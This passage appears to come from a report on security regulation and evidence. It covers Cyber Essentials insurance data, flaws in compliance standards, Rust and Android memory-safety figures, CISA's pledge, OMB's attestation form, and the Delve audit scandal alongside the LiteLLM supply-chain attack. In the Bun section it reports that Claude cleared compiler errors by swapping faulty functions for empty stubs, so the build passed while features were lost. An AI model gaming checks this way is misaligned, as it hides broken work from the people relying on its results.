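The government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials reduces harm comes from insurance claims. Feryal Clark, then the cybersecurity minister, said in her anniversary speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%, which it attributes to the NCSC's annual review for 2023.

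The NCSC says that the 92% comes from the provider of the free insurance that companies receive with their certificate. This matters because companies may forget they have a free policy, whereas those that buy cyber insurance may do so because they expect trouble. Assured (2025), a cybersecurity news site, cites a government finding that policyholders rarely claim even when they are eligible, because they worry about the cost. The brochure also applies the 92% to companies with the five controls in place, while the NCSC's other account applies it to companies with the certificate. The figure can't describe both groups, because plenty of companies have the controls but no certificate.

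Still, a 92% gap is large, and it would take a lot of bias to explain all of it. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 uncertified companies make a claim, and 8 of every 10,000 certified ones. Suppose too that certified companies are careful enough to have half as many incidents even without the scheme, and that they claim for half as large a share of their incidents as other companies do. If the certificate did nothing, they would make about 25 claims per 10,000 companies, so 8 would still be a reduction of about two-thirds. To explain the whole gap, the combined biases would have to cut claims to less than a twelfth. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence, though not proof, that the scheme does some good against the simple attacks it was meant for, but it is a poor estimate of how much.

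The obvious check would be to compare certified organisations with reported incidents, but the government lacks the data to do this. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, was asked in Parliament how many organisations that had reported incidents were already in the scheme. He replied that officials know who holds a certificate but have no data on whether those organisations reported an incident in the past year, and he cited the insurance figures instead.

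Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to hold a certificate have fewer incidents through those suppliers. Pye Tait Consulting asked the companies it surveyed whether they had noticed such a reduction, but their answers are again impressions.

### Certified and uncertified apps

Breach lists and insurance claims depend on what companies notice and choose to report. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the same tests on certified and uncertified products.

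In *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues compared certified and uncertified phone apps that control smart-home devices such as cameras and locks. They took all 11 such apps that ioXt, an industry alliance, had certified by January 2023, and 11 comparable apps without a certificate, and read the decompiled code for ten common mistakes in the use of encryption. They found 35 vulnerabilities in nine of the certified apps and 22 in eight of the uncertified ones. The two groups had similar rates for most kinds of mistake.

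Some of the flaws could expose camera images or let an attacker steal a user's login. In one case, an app from the smart-home platform Tuya, the programmers seemed to have hidden the flaw on purpose. The app used a weak form of encryption called ECB, in which identical pieces of data produce identical scrambled pieces, so patterns remain visible. The program built the name "ECB" by altering the name of a stronger form, so a reviewer skimming the code or searching it for "ECB" would miss it. Three automated tools the researchers tried also missed it.

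The study covered 22 apps, too few to rule out a modest benefit from certification, and the researchers caution that the comparison may not hold for smart-home apps in general. The results do make a large benefit unlikely for this certificate and these mistakes. As with payment card assessments, the vendor chooses and pays the firm that certifies its product.

The certifiers may not have broken their own rules. Mandal and colleagues couldn't say for certain whether the flawed apps violated the ioXt standard, because some requirements applied only "where possible" and others let the tester decide what counted as a failure.

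### What perfect compliance leaves open

Such vague wording is also common in older, more important standards. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examines what could go wrong in an organisation that followed a standard exactly and did nothing more. It covers three American standards: the tax authority's rules for agencies that handle federal tax data, the payment card standard, and a set of rules for the electric grid.

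At least three researchers read each standard line by line and recorded problems independently. They kept only the problems they all agreed on, which left 148, including 81 in the tax rules. Some rules contained a security hole. For example, the tax rules describe how to restore a system from a backup after an attack but don't tell staff to check that the backup is clean, so staff might reinstall the attacker's software along with the data. Other rules lacked a necessary step. Agencies must list the devices on their network but need not compare the list with the devices that ought to be there, so an intruder's computer could end up in the official inventory. A few rules were impossible to enforce, such as requirements for guards and badge readers that applied to people working from home.

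The tax authority required organisations to make staff change their passwords regularly. This was worse than having no rule, because research had shown that it encouraged people to write their new passwords down near their desks.

The researchers criticised the payment card standard's rules on scope. As they read them, a company could pass with no security at all outside the part of its network that holds card data, provided that part was well protected. Heartland's attackers had entered through the network outside that part.

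Four experts then reviewed 49 of the 148 problems: two officials from New York City's cybersecurity agency, a co-author of the grid rules and a member of the card standards council. They confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its consequences in a real organisation. They judged another 10 plausible in other organisations and rejected three. The researchers had deliberately included most of the problems they considered serious, so the experts might not have confirmed the same share of the rest. The panel was also small, though all its members worked with these standards and had more reason to defend than criticise them.

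NIST has insisted that such standards were never meant to be checklists, but all four experts said they had seen auditors use them that way. New York's officials spent about four months preparing for a tax-data audit in early 2018, in which three auditors went through the document line by line.

New York officials rejected some of the problems because they already did more than the rules require. The tax rules don't protect the names of a taxpayer's spouse or children, which an attacker could use to write convincing fraudulent emails. The officials dismissed this because they encrypt the whole tax record, as they said any competent agency would, but the rules don't require it. New York also had a board that approved every change to its systems, and software that raised an alarm when a new device joined the network. These measures closed several of the gaps, but the rules don't require them.

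Going beyond the rules seems to be normal. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, in *Above and Beyond* (2022), surveyed 40 security professionals in American organisations that provide essential services, and 37 said their employers had added measures for risks the standards left out. Common additions included a second proof of identity at login and regular reviews of who can access which accounts. Only 10 thought that compliance alone provided even baseline security. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, so the sample probably leans towards people interested in the subject. They also relied largely on the participants' own view of what a standard requires.

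If most compliant organisations do more than the standard requires, a low breach rate among them may result as much from the extra measures as from the standard, which complicates any comparison of breach rates. Some organisations might never have hired the staff who thought of those measures without a compliance requirement. Others might have spent the money better without the audit. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues on the 2020 study had a tenth of its workforce working only on compliance.

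### Whether anyone enforces the rules

Even a well-written standard can reduce breaches only if organisations follow it. Mitch and colleagues identify four things a security regime needs to get organisations to comply: someone with enough authority, money and expertise to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify that organisations meet them, and penalties or lost benefits for those that don't. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied.

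That finding concerns only compliance, because the RAND team had too little public data to rank the regimes on breaches. Their cases do show how a regime can fail before the quality of its rules matters.

The electric grid's rules were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005, Congress gave the industry body that wrote them the power to punish violations, and one energy company has since had to pay a $10 million fine. The federal programme that approves cloud services for government use already has authority but struggles to keep up with applications, and some agencies have responded to the delays by using unapproved services.

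US hospitals are subject to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, but enforcement has weakened. Between 2010 and 2023, the office that enforces it lost 30% of its investigators and at one point had only 60, while complaints and reported incidents rose substantially. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the office's audits were too narrow to assess whether hospitals and other providers were protecting electronic patient records.

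## Memory-safe languages and the US Secure by Design pledge

Many of the rules that auditors check in hospitals and small firms deal with the consequences of flawed software. Staff install updates to fix programmers' mistakes, and they scan for malware because attackers exploit those mistakes. Software makers can also rule out some kinds of mistake before a product ships. Google has published several years of data on how well this works for one large kind, the memory-safety flaw. The US government has tried to spread better practice across the industry through a voluntary pledge and a form that suppliers to federal agencies had to sign.

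### Reading past the end of a list

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered slots. Suppose a program stores a list of three numbers and a user asks for the hundredth. C, an old language that programmers still use for operating systems, doesn't stop the program from returning whatever is stored where the hundredth number would be. The chapter *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* in the Rust Book, a textbook on the newer language Rust, calls this a buffer overread. An attacker who controls the position can read unrelated data, such as a password. In a buffer overflow, the program writes outside the list instead of reading outside it. This can be worse, because the attacker may overwrite data that determines what the program does next.

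Rust is a memory-safe language, so its ordinary code can't reach memory in this way. If a user asks a Rust program for the hundredth item in a list of three numbers, the program stops with an error message. The program checks the position while it runs, because nobody can know beforehand which position a user will ask for. An attacker might still be able to crash the program, but can't read the neighbouring data.

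Rust's compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program, also catches attempts to use released memory before the program runs. Programs release memory they no longer need so that it can hold something else. If one part of a program keeps the old address and uses it later, it may read or change data that now belongs to another part. The Rust Book's *Validating References with Lifetimes* gives an example. A block of code creates a variable `x`, stores its address in `r`, and ends, at which point `x` disappears. The next line tries to print whatever `r` points to. The compiler compares how long `r` and `x` last, reports that `x` "does not live long enough", and does not produce a program.

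The compiler also rejects some harmless programs, so programmers sometimes have to rearrange code that would have worked. In one of the textbook's examples, a function picks the longer of two pieces of text, and the program prints the result after the shorter one has been freed from memory. A human reader can tell that the longer text is still there, but the compiler rejects the program because it doesn't work out which of the two the function returns.

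### Unsafe blocks

An operating system has to control hardware and call older libraries in C, and Rust's compiler can't check whether such operations are safe, so programmers put them in blocks marked `unsafe`. According to the Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do*, these blocks permit only five extra operations, including following a raw memory address and calling C functions. The compiler still checks everything else in the block, but the programmer alone must make sure those five operations are safe, as C programmers must throughout their code.

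Rust programmers often write a comment beside an unsafe block to explain why it is safe. The compiler ignores these comments, so their accuracy depends on the people who write and review them. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an incorrect comment in Binder, a Linux driver that passes messages between parts of Android. The programmer had written that a certain type of item was always either in its owner's list or in no list. But another function moved such items to a temporary list and then released the lock that protected them. Two parts of the driver could therefore change the same item at once and corrupt memory.

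The first flaw in Linux's Rust code to receive an official vulnerability number appeared in an announcement that also covered more than 150 flaws in C code. Comparing those counts overstates Rust's advantage, because Linux contains far more C. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* reported that the Rust flaw did not let attackers steal data or take over a machine. The database entry also describes only crashes, but its severity score of 7.8 out of 10 is based on the assumption that someone with access to the machine could also read and alter data.

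### Android's vulnerabilities since 2019

Android allows a better comparison because its developers now write large amounts of code in both memory-safe and memory-unsafe languages. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, when the team began moving new work to memory-safe languages, to 24% in 2024. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The usual figure in the industry is about 70%.

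Google says the absolute number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023. This matters because a share can fall when other flaws become more common. Google had counted 27 memory-safety flaws by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code, and in 2024 most of Android was still in languages without memory safety. Google says that flaws in any piece of code become rarer as people find and fix them, so most flaws are in new or recently changed code. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, a fraction e^(−t/λ) of the original flaws remains after t years. In its simulation, Google used an average of 2.5 years, based on its own projects. After five years, e^(−2) or about 14% of the flaws would remain, so new code would have 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes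 that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software in 2022, the ratio is 3.4.

A company can therefore leave its old C code in place, apart from fixing bugs, and write new features in a safe language. Google simulated a code base that doubles every six years while its developers take ten years to switch to a safe language. By the end of the simulation, memory-safety flaws had fallen sharply even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

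The decline in Android matches the simulation, but Google had no control case to compare it with. Google was also strengthening its old code during these years, and thinks this may explain why the results were even better than the simulation predicted. The decay formula also relies on counts of flaws that somebody has found, so if researchers look mainly at new code, old code will seem safer than it is.

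Vander Stoep also compared the flaw rates of the two kinds of code. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Google had found one in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. About 4% of that Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If programmers made as many mistakes there as in C and C++, those lines alone would contain about 200 flaws.

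One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, and the Rust code is newer, so attackers and researchers have had less time to study it. The Binder flaw became public a month after Vander Stoep's article. But even if Google had missed nine out of ten flaws in its Rust code and none in its C and C++ code, the Rust code would still have 500 times fewer flaws per line. The gap is far larger than any benefit researchers have measured for a security certificate, though it concerns only one class of flaw.

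The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading image files, and Google fixed it before any public release. It would have been hard to exploit anyway. Android's default memory manager, Scudo, surrounds large pieces of data with areas that no program may touch, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently changing other data. Phone makers don't have to use Scudo, although Google is trying to make it mandatory.

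Google had previously relied on testing and on measures that make flaws harder to exploit. One testing method was fuzzing, in which a tool feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to a program and checks for crashes. Google still uses fuzzing, but people have continued to find vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code. Testing also has to continue for as long as programmers introduce new flaws.

The switch also seems to have saved Google some work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of programmers. Teams may still have chosen Rust for simpler tasks, which would exaggerate its benefits.

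### What memory safety leaves out

Memory safety would not have stopped Heartland's attackers, because SQL injection is also possible in memory-safe languages. It would not have stopped Target's attackers either, because they had a contractor's password, and software that gives anyone with the right password access to the cash registers is working as intended.

The Rust Project's list of things that Rust considers "safe" includes having a race condition, overflowing an integer, and deleting the production database. A program that does any of these things is probably wrong, but the Rust Project considers it impractical for a language to rule them out. Designers who restrict what an AI agent can do face a similar limit, because an agent can cause harm using only the actions they allow.

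By 2025, memory-safety flaws made up less than a fifth of Android's vulnerabilities. Google argues that they still matter out of proportion to their number, because they tend to be more severe and easier to exploit remotely. An attacker can also use them to get around defences that are otherwise sound.

### Proving a whole system correct

A mathematical proof can cover much more than memory safety, but few organisations have been willing to pay for one. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense tried to create a market for systems with such proofs through its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Government evaluators placed products in classes from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). For A1, a developer had to specify the system's design mathematically and prove that the design obeyed a security policy, such as keeping secret data from users without clearance.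 The developer also had to show, less formally, that the code matched the design.

Only a handful of products reached an A1 rating. Evaluations took years, and by the time a product was rated, competitors were selling faster machines with more features. Government agencies, the main customers for such systems, often bought ordinary products instead. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a secure system for its VAX computers, aiming for an A1 rating, but cancelled it in 1990.

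In 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA went further and proved that the C code of seL4 does what its mathematical specification requires for every possible input. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. The proof, which was checked by computer, rules out buffer overflows in the kernel and also the logic errors that Rust's compiler would accept.

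The proof took specialists far longer than writing the kernel, even though seL4 is tiny compared with Linux or Android. The researchers also assumed that the processor works as documented, that the compiler translates the C code correctly, and that a few unverified parts, such as the start-up code, contain no mistakes. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors. The guarantee covers only the kernel, so a banking app running on seL4 could still send money to the wrong account.

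### Rewriting old code with AI

Using Rust takes much less work than writing a proof, but a company with a large program in an older language used to have to spend years rewriting it or wait for the number of old flaws to fall. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much faster rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner and his team had written Bun in Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. They tested every change with a tool that detects memory errors and fuzzed the program around the clock, yet they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks.

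The team originally planned a stricter set of coding rules. Sumner was doubtful because reviewers have to enforce such rules. Google's rules for C++ are 31,000 words long. Rust's compiler would enforce the most important rules on every line outside an unsafe block.

In May 2026, Sumner had Anthropic's AI model Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others checked it for mistakes. The first full attempt at compiling produced about 16,000 errors, which Claude then worked through. At one stage it got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but left Bun without those features. Sumner had to change its instructions.

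The compiler could not check that the new program did the same things as the old one, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, about 60,000 of them on one version of Linux. After 11 days, the new version passed them all on every platform. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features.

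The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the step never ran for users. The code was valid, so the compiler did not flag it. The AI reviewers also caught a memory error in code that had compiled without errors. The program gave memory to a C library and then freed it while the library was still using it.

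About 4% of Bun's new code is in unsafe blocks, roughly the same share as in Android. The new version fixes 128 bugs reproducible in the last Zig version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6.

Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and employs Sumner, so he had reasons to present both the rewrite and the model favourably. He also says that other Zig projects don't have Bun's problems, which came partly from mixing two ways of managing memory. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), recalls that Sumner used to take on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from revisiting hasty code. The method also needs a thorough set of tests that don't depend on the old language, which many old programs lack. For companies that have such tests, cost is now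 a much weaker reason to stay with an unsafe language.

### The Secure by Design pledge

Google and Bun changed languages because they expected to benefit. CISA tried to persuade other software makers to improve their products through public promises. In May 2024, it launched the Secure by Design pledge with 68 companies. Each agreed to work for a year towards seven goals, which The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists:

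- wider use of a second proof of identity at login
- an end to default passwords
- the elimination of entire categories of vulnerability
- more customers installing security updates
- a published policy on how outsiders can report flaws
- fuller data in public reports of vulnerabilities
- more information for customers about break-ins

Some of these goals concern the product's design. If a device has no default password, an attacker can't look one up in the manual. Requiring a second proof of identity protects against stolen passwords, but memory safety does not. Other goals, such as the policy on reporting flaws, require a document that readers can find on the company's website.

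Signing the pledge committed a company to very little. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* describes it as a "good-faith effort" towards the goals. The text CISA published lets companies decide how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate it. They may start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted at the start that the goals were not legally binding and that CISA could do little if companies picked only the goals they liked. Britain, by contrast, had passed a law against default passwords on smart devices.

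The companies also wrote their own progress reports. CISA collected them on a web page, with a notice that it did not endorse the companies or their products. When The Record asked CISA's Jack Cable how many signers had shown that they met all the goals, he replied that they had promised to demonstrate "measurable progress" within a year, and that some were beginning to publish reports. CISA had also decided not to remove companies that fell behind, so a company could sign and stay on the list without doing anything.

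Six months after the launch, the companies The Record contacted said they had made significant improvements. These accounts may well be true, but the companies chose what to report, and some would have made the same improvements without a pledge. Google's Android figures show what stronger evidence could look like, because they cover one class of flaw across a whole product for six years, including the year the count went up.

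CISA later counted more than 250 signers of the pledge, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), from the security company Bright Defense, gives a figure of 367 for July 2026. The agency now files its launch announcement under "Archived Content", but the pledge remains open and voluntary, as is the accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Bright Defense recommends the list of signers to buyers as a starting point for checking suppliers. That use makes a promise to improve a product's design one more item on a purchasing checklist, and an uninformative one, since any maker of business software can join the pledge by email.

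### The federal attestation form

The US government had more power over companies that wanted to sell it software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) traces the security requirements for these companies to an executive order President Biden issued in May 2021. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, then told agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using their products. CISA wrote a standard version, the "Common Form", which agencies across the government began using in 2024.

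A supplier that signed the form stated that it followed certain practices for developing software securely. Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, explains in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the practices came from NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*. The form covered only the framework practices that the government had selected to match the executive order.

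The form was a self-attestation, so in most cases an agency had only the supplier's word. A company with a serious security programme would have records to support its answers, but agencies did not routinely inspect them. Suppliers did have some reason to be honest, because knowingly making a false statement to the federal government is a crime. But the form covered how the company worked, and a supplier could truthfully sign it for a product written entirely in C, which is not memory-safe.

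The Trump administration first abandoned a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry took this as a sign that the form itself would be dropped. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement in a four-paragraph memorandum. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's reasons. OMB called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also objected that the requirement had kept agencies from developing rules suited to their needs and had ignored the danger of insecure hardware.

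Lipner disputes that the form was a burden. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form left out too much of the NIST framework, and he expects any company with a mature security programme would meet the whole framework anyway. Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds ‘unproven and burdensome’ Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026) also reported dismay among experts.

If Lipner is right, the form was a small burden on careful companies, but it can't have changed much about how they worked. Any benefit had to come from less careful companies, and a self-signed statement is poor evidence about their practices, as the Department of Defense had already found with its own contractors. OMB was also right that the form was unproven, although agencies had used it for less than two years, which is little time to show whether it works. The objection about hardware is weaker, since OMB could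 have added hardware to the form.

OMB replaced the common requirement with a risk-informed one, under which each agency now decides what assurance it needs. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. An agency may still ask for the old form, or for a list of a product's components, if its own risk assessment supports doing so. Agencies with the staff to write their own questions could end up asking better ones.

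Lawyers disagree about whether suppliers will find the new system easier. The law firm Wiley notes in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the old form had caused some uncertainty, while Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), expects more uncertainty without it. A company that sells to ten agencies may now have to answer anywhere from zero to ten different sets of questions.

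## Security certificates in the AI supply chain: the Delve affair

Software suppliers to private companies can largely avoid answering a different set of questions from each customer by hiring an outside auditor once and showing the report to every customer who asks. AI start-ups need such reports to win large customers, and other start-ups sell them software that promises to speed up the audit. In March 2026, an anonymous customer of Delve, which sells such software, accused it of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Less than a week later, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a popular AI tool whose maker had reportedly used Delve for its certificates.

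### What the auditors examine

American customers most often ask for a SOC 2 report. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, sets the criteria, and an independent accounting firm must carry out the examination. The result is an attestation by the auditor, though people call it a certificate. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the examination covers controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

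For a SOC 2 Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The company describes its own system and supplies the list of controls, so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have promised quite different things. The auditor has to design the tests and write the conclusions. Most tests check records, such as whether a sample of new employees completed security training, and the auditor doesn't have to try to break into the company's systems.

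ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company must assess its risks, choose controls to address them and review both regularly. An outside certifier audits this management system. According to *General Conditions and Procedural Guidelines for TRNA Audits* (2025), auditors from the certifier TÜV Rheinland first check whether the company is ready for the main audit by reading its documents, looking at conditions on site and talking to staff.

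ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to organisations that develop or use AI. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body EVS, describes a companion standard on certifiers' competence. Neither ISO certificate requires anyone to test the AI system by attacking it. In principle, a company could obtain the AI certificate for a chatbot that users can easily trick, as long as it had assessed that risk and put someone in charge of it.

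AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to the standard, says it includes quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent, and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Audit firms such as Schellman collect the rest of the evidence.

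Some companies hold several of these. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced an AIUC-1 certificate in addition to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II report. The accounting firm KPMG also holds an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers a single agent that interviews staff by voice to record their expertise. KPMG lists Cursor, Harvey, Fin and Lovable among the other holders. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

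### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted the company, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve promised to prepare companies for an audit in days rather than months.

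In late December 2025, an unknown sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik acknowledged to clients that human error had exposed the document, but said that the reports were valid and the allegation of fraud was false.

An employee of one client then investigated with users at several others. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published under a pseudonym in March, presents the results. The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contained the same clumsy sentence about the client's cloud systems. DeepDelver found identical tests and results in all 259 Type II reports, for which an auditor must test each control. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its company.

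Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Because many small software companies work in much the same way, templates could explain the shared descriptions and perhaps the shared test procedures, but not the shared findings. According to all 259 Type II reports, no customer had left the company during the period under review. If 99% of such companies kept every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.99 to the power of 259, or about 7%. At 95%, the chance would be about one in 600,000.

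Every Type II report listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, with a note that the auditor could not test it because no cyber incident had occurred. An auditor could have tested it without an incident by asking to see the policy.

The leaked documents were drafts, so auditors might have corrected them before signing. DeepDelver compared some of them with the final versions that clients had published and reports that only the signature had changed. Other people can check the counts, because DeepDelver posted the files. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that Delve marked training as complete for employees who had done none. These claims are harder to verify because they rest on screenshots and an anonymous account. The writer admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, which makes the story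 more believable but also gives the writer a reason to blame Delve.

On 20 March, Delve replied that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, and that only independent licensed auditors issue final reports. Even if this is true, it does not answer the main accusation, that Delve wrote the conclusions and the auditors signed them. Four days later, Delve offered its customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests.

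Y Combinator asked Delve to leave. Sebastian Hills reports in the news site Villpress that the accelerator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said the reason was a breakdown of trust. Kocalar confirmed the split, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). Tan's decision shows that an early backer had lost confidence in the founders, but it is not a finding about the audit reports.

Some customers left too, and Inc. names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among those that announced a move to a rival. Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable has said it is not a Delve customer, though it may have been one earlier. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions that a class action followed. The lawsuit's claims are also only accusations until a court rules on them.

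### How malware got into LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets programmers send requests to more than 100 AI models through a single interface. It handles the access keys for all the AI services a customer uses, so anyone who compromises it can steal many keys at once. The company behind it advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification on its website. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the work for both.

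The attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known flaws. On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of it. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system, the automated process that turns source code into finished releases, without specifying which version to use. The build system also held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM, in an environment that several tasks shared.

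On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which programmers install Python software. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) explains that one version ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program did not use LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

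A mistake in the attackers' code crashed some of the infected computers. A researcher at the company FutureSearch traced a crash to LiteLLM, and PyPI blocked both versions after they had been available for about 40 minutes. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, counted about 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM in a single day, a rate of about 95,000 every 40 minutes. The number of victims must be lower, because some downloads would have been of older versions and some systems download the same package repeatedly.

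Soon after the attack, NetSPI and Trend Micro both blamed hijacked accounts belonging to LiteLLM's maintainers. LiteLLM traced the breach to Trivy in its own explanation three days later.

### What an honest audit could have caught

LiteLLM identified three weaknesses that made the damage worse: the permanent credentials, the unspecified version of Trivy and the shared build environment. An honest auditor could easily have missed all of them, because SOC 2 does not prescribe how a company should load its tools, and the auditor tests the controls the company lists. Auditors also tend to look favorably on the use of a security scanner such as Trivy.

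One SOC 2 criterion, CC9.2, does concern supplier management, and the AICPA has said that auditors can use it to report failures in that area. An auditor would probably have asked for a list of suppliers and evidence that somebody had reviewed them. Aqua, a security company, would have looked like a safe choice until 19 March. The attack on LiteLLM came only five days after the attack on Trivy, so a yearly audit was unlikely to fall between them.

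An auditor would have had a better chance of finding the stored credentials, because they were a lasting weakness and SOC 2 covers access to sensitive systems. A tester hired to attack the build system would have had an even better chance. An honest audit might therefore have helped, but customers could not have counted on it. Heartland's card-industry assessors had also approved the company when intruders were already in its network.

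If the allegations against Delve are true, its clients' customers were harmed whether or not an attack followed, because they relied on an examination that nobody had carried out.

### Fixed versions and separate build machines

Changes to the build system would have dealt with the attack more directly. The simplest is to pin each tool, which means specifying the exact version that the build may use. A version label alone is not enough for this. Aqua reported that the attackers had also hijacked some of the labels that point to particular versions of Trivy, so someone who requested an old version by its label could have received new, malicious code.

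Programmers can avoid this by also recording a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash. If LiteLLM had recorded the hash of a clean copy of Trivy and made its build system check each copy against it, the system would have rejected the malicious copy, whatever its label.

Pinning protected some of LiteLLM's customers. The company also distributes its product as a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. According to a maintainer NetSPI cites, customers who used the official image avoided the malware because the image contained pinned versions. Customers who fetched the newest version from PyPI during the 40 minutes got the malware, although the company's certificates were the same for both groups.

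Pinning a file by its hash guarantees only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, so it doesn't help if the file was already malicious. Pinned tools also miss security fixes until someone updates them. Trend Micro recommends waiting before installing any new release, so that other people find the malware first. This only works if enough people install the release sooner and one of them notices the malware. In LiteLLM's case, a mistake by the attackers exposed the attack.

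Short-lived credentials would have left less to steal. Instead of storing a permanent password for PyPI, a build system can request a credential that expires within minutes each time it publishes a release. A thief could not save this credential for later, but malware running during the release could use it immediately or alter the package before the system published it.

For that reason, short-lived credentials work best when the company separates its build tasks. If LiteLLM had run Trivy on a machine with no access to the publishing credentials, the malicious scanner could have read LiteLLM's source code, which is public anyway, but it could not have published a release. LiteLLM would still have had to trust the tools it used to publish. An auditor could check for all these measures by reading the build system's configuration.

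LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused new releases and changed parts of its release process. It also hired Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, to investigate. On 30 March, it said it would seek a new SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certificate with the help of Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and that it was looking for independent auditors.

### Adding attacks to the accountants' report

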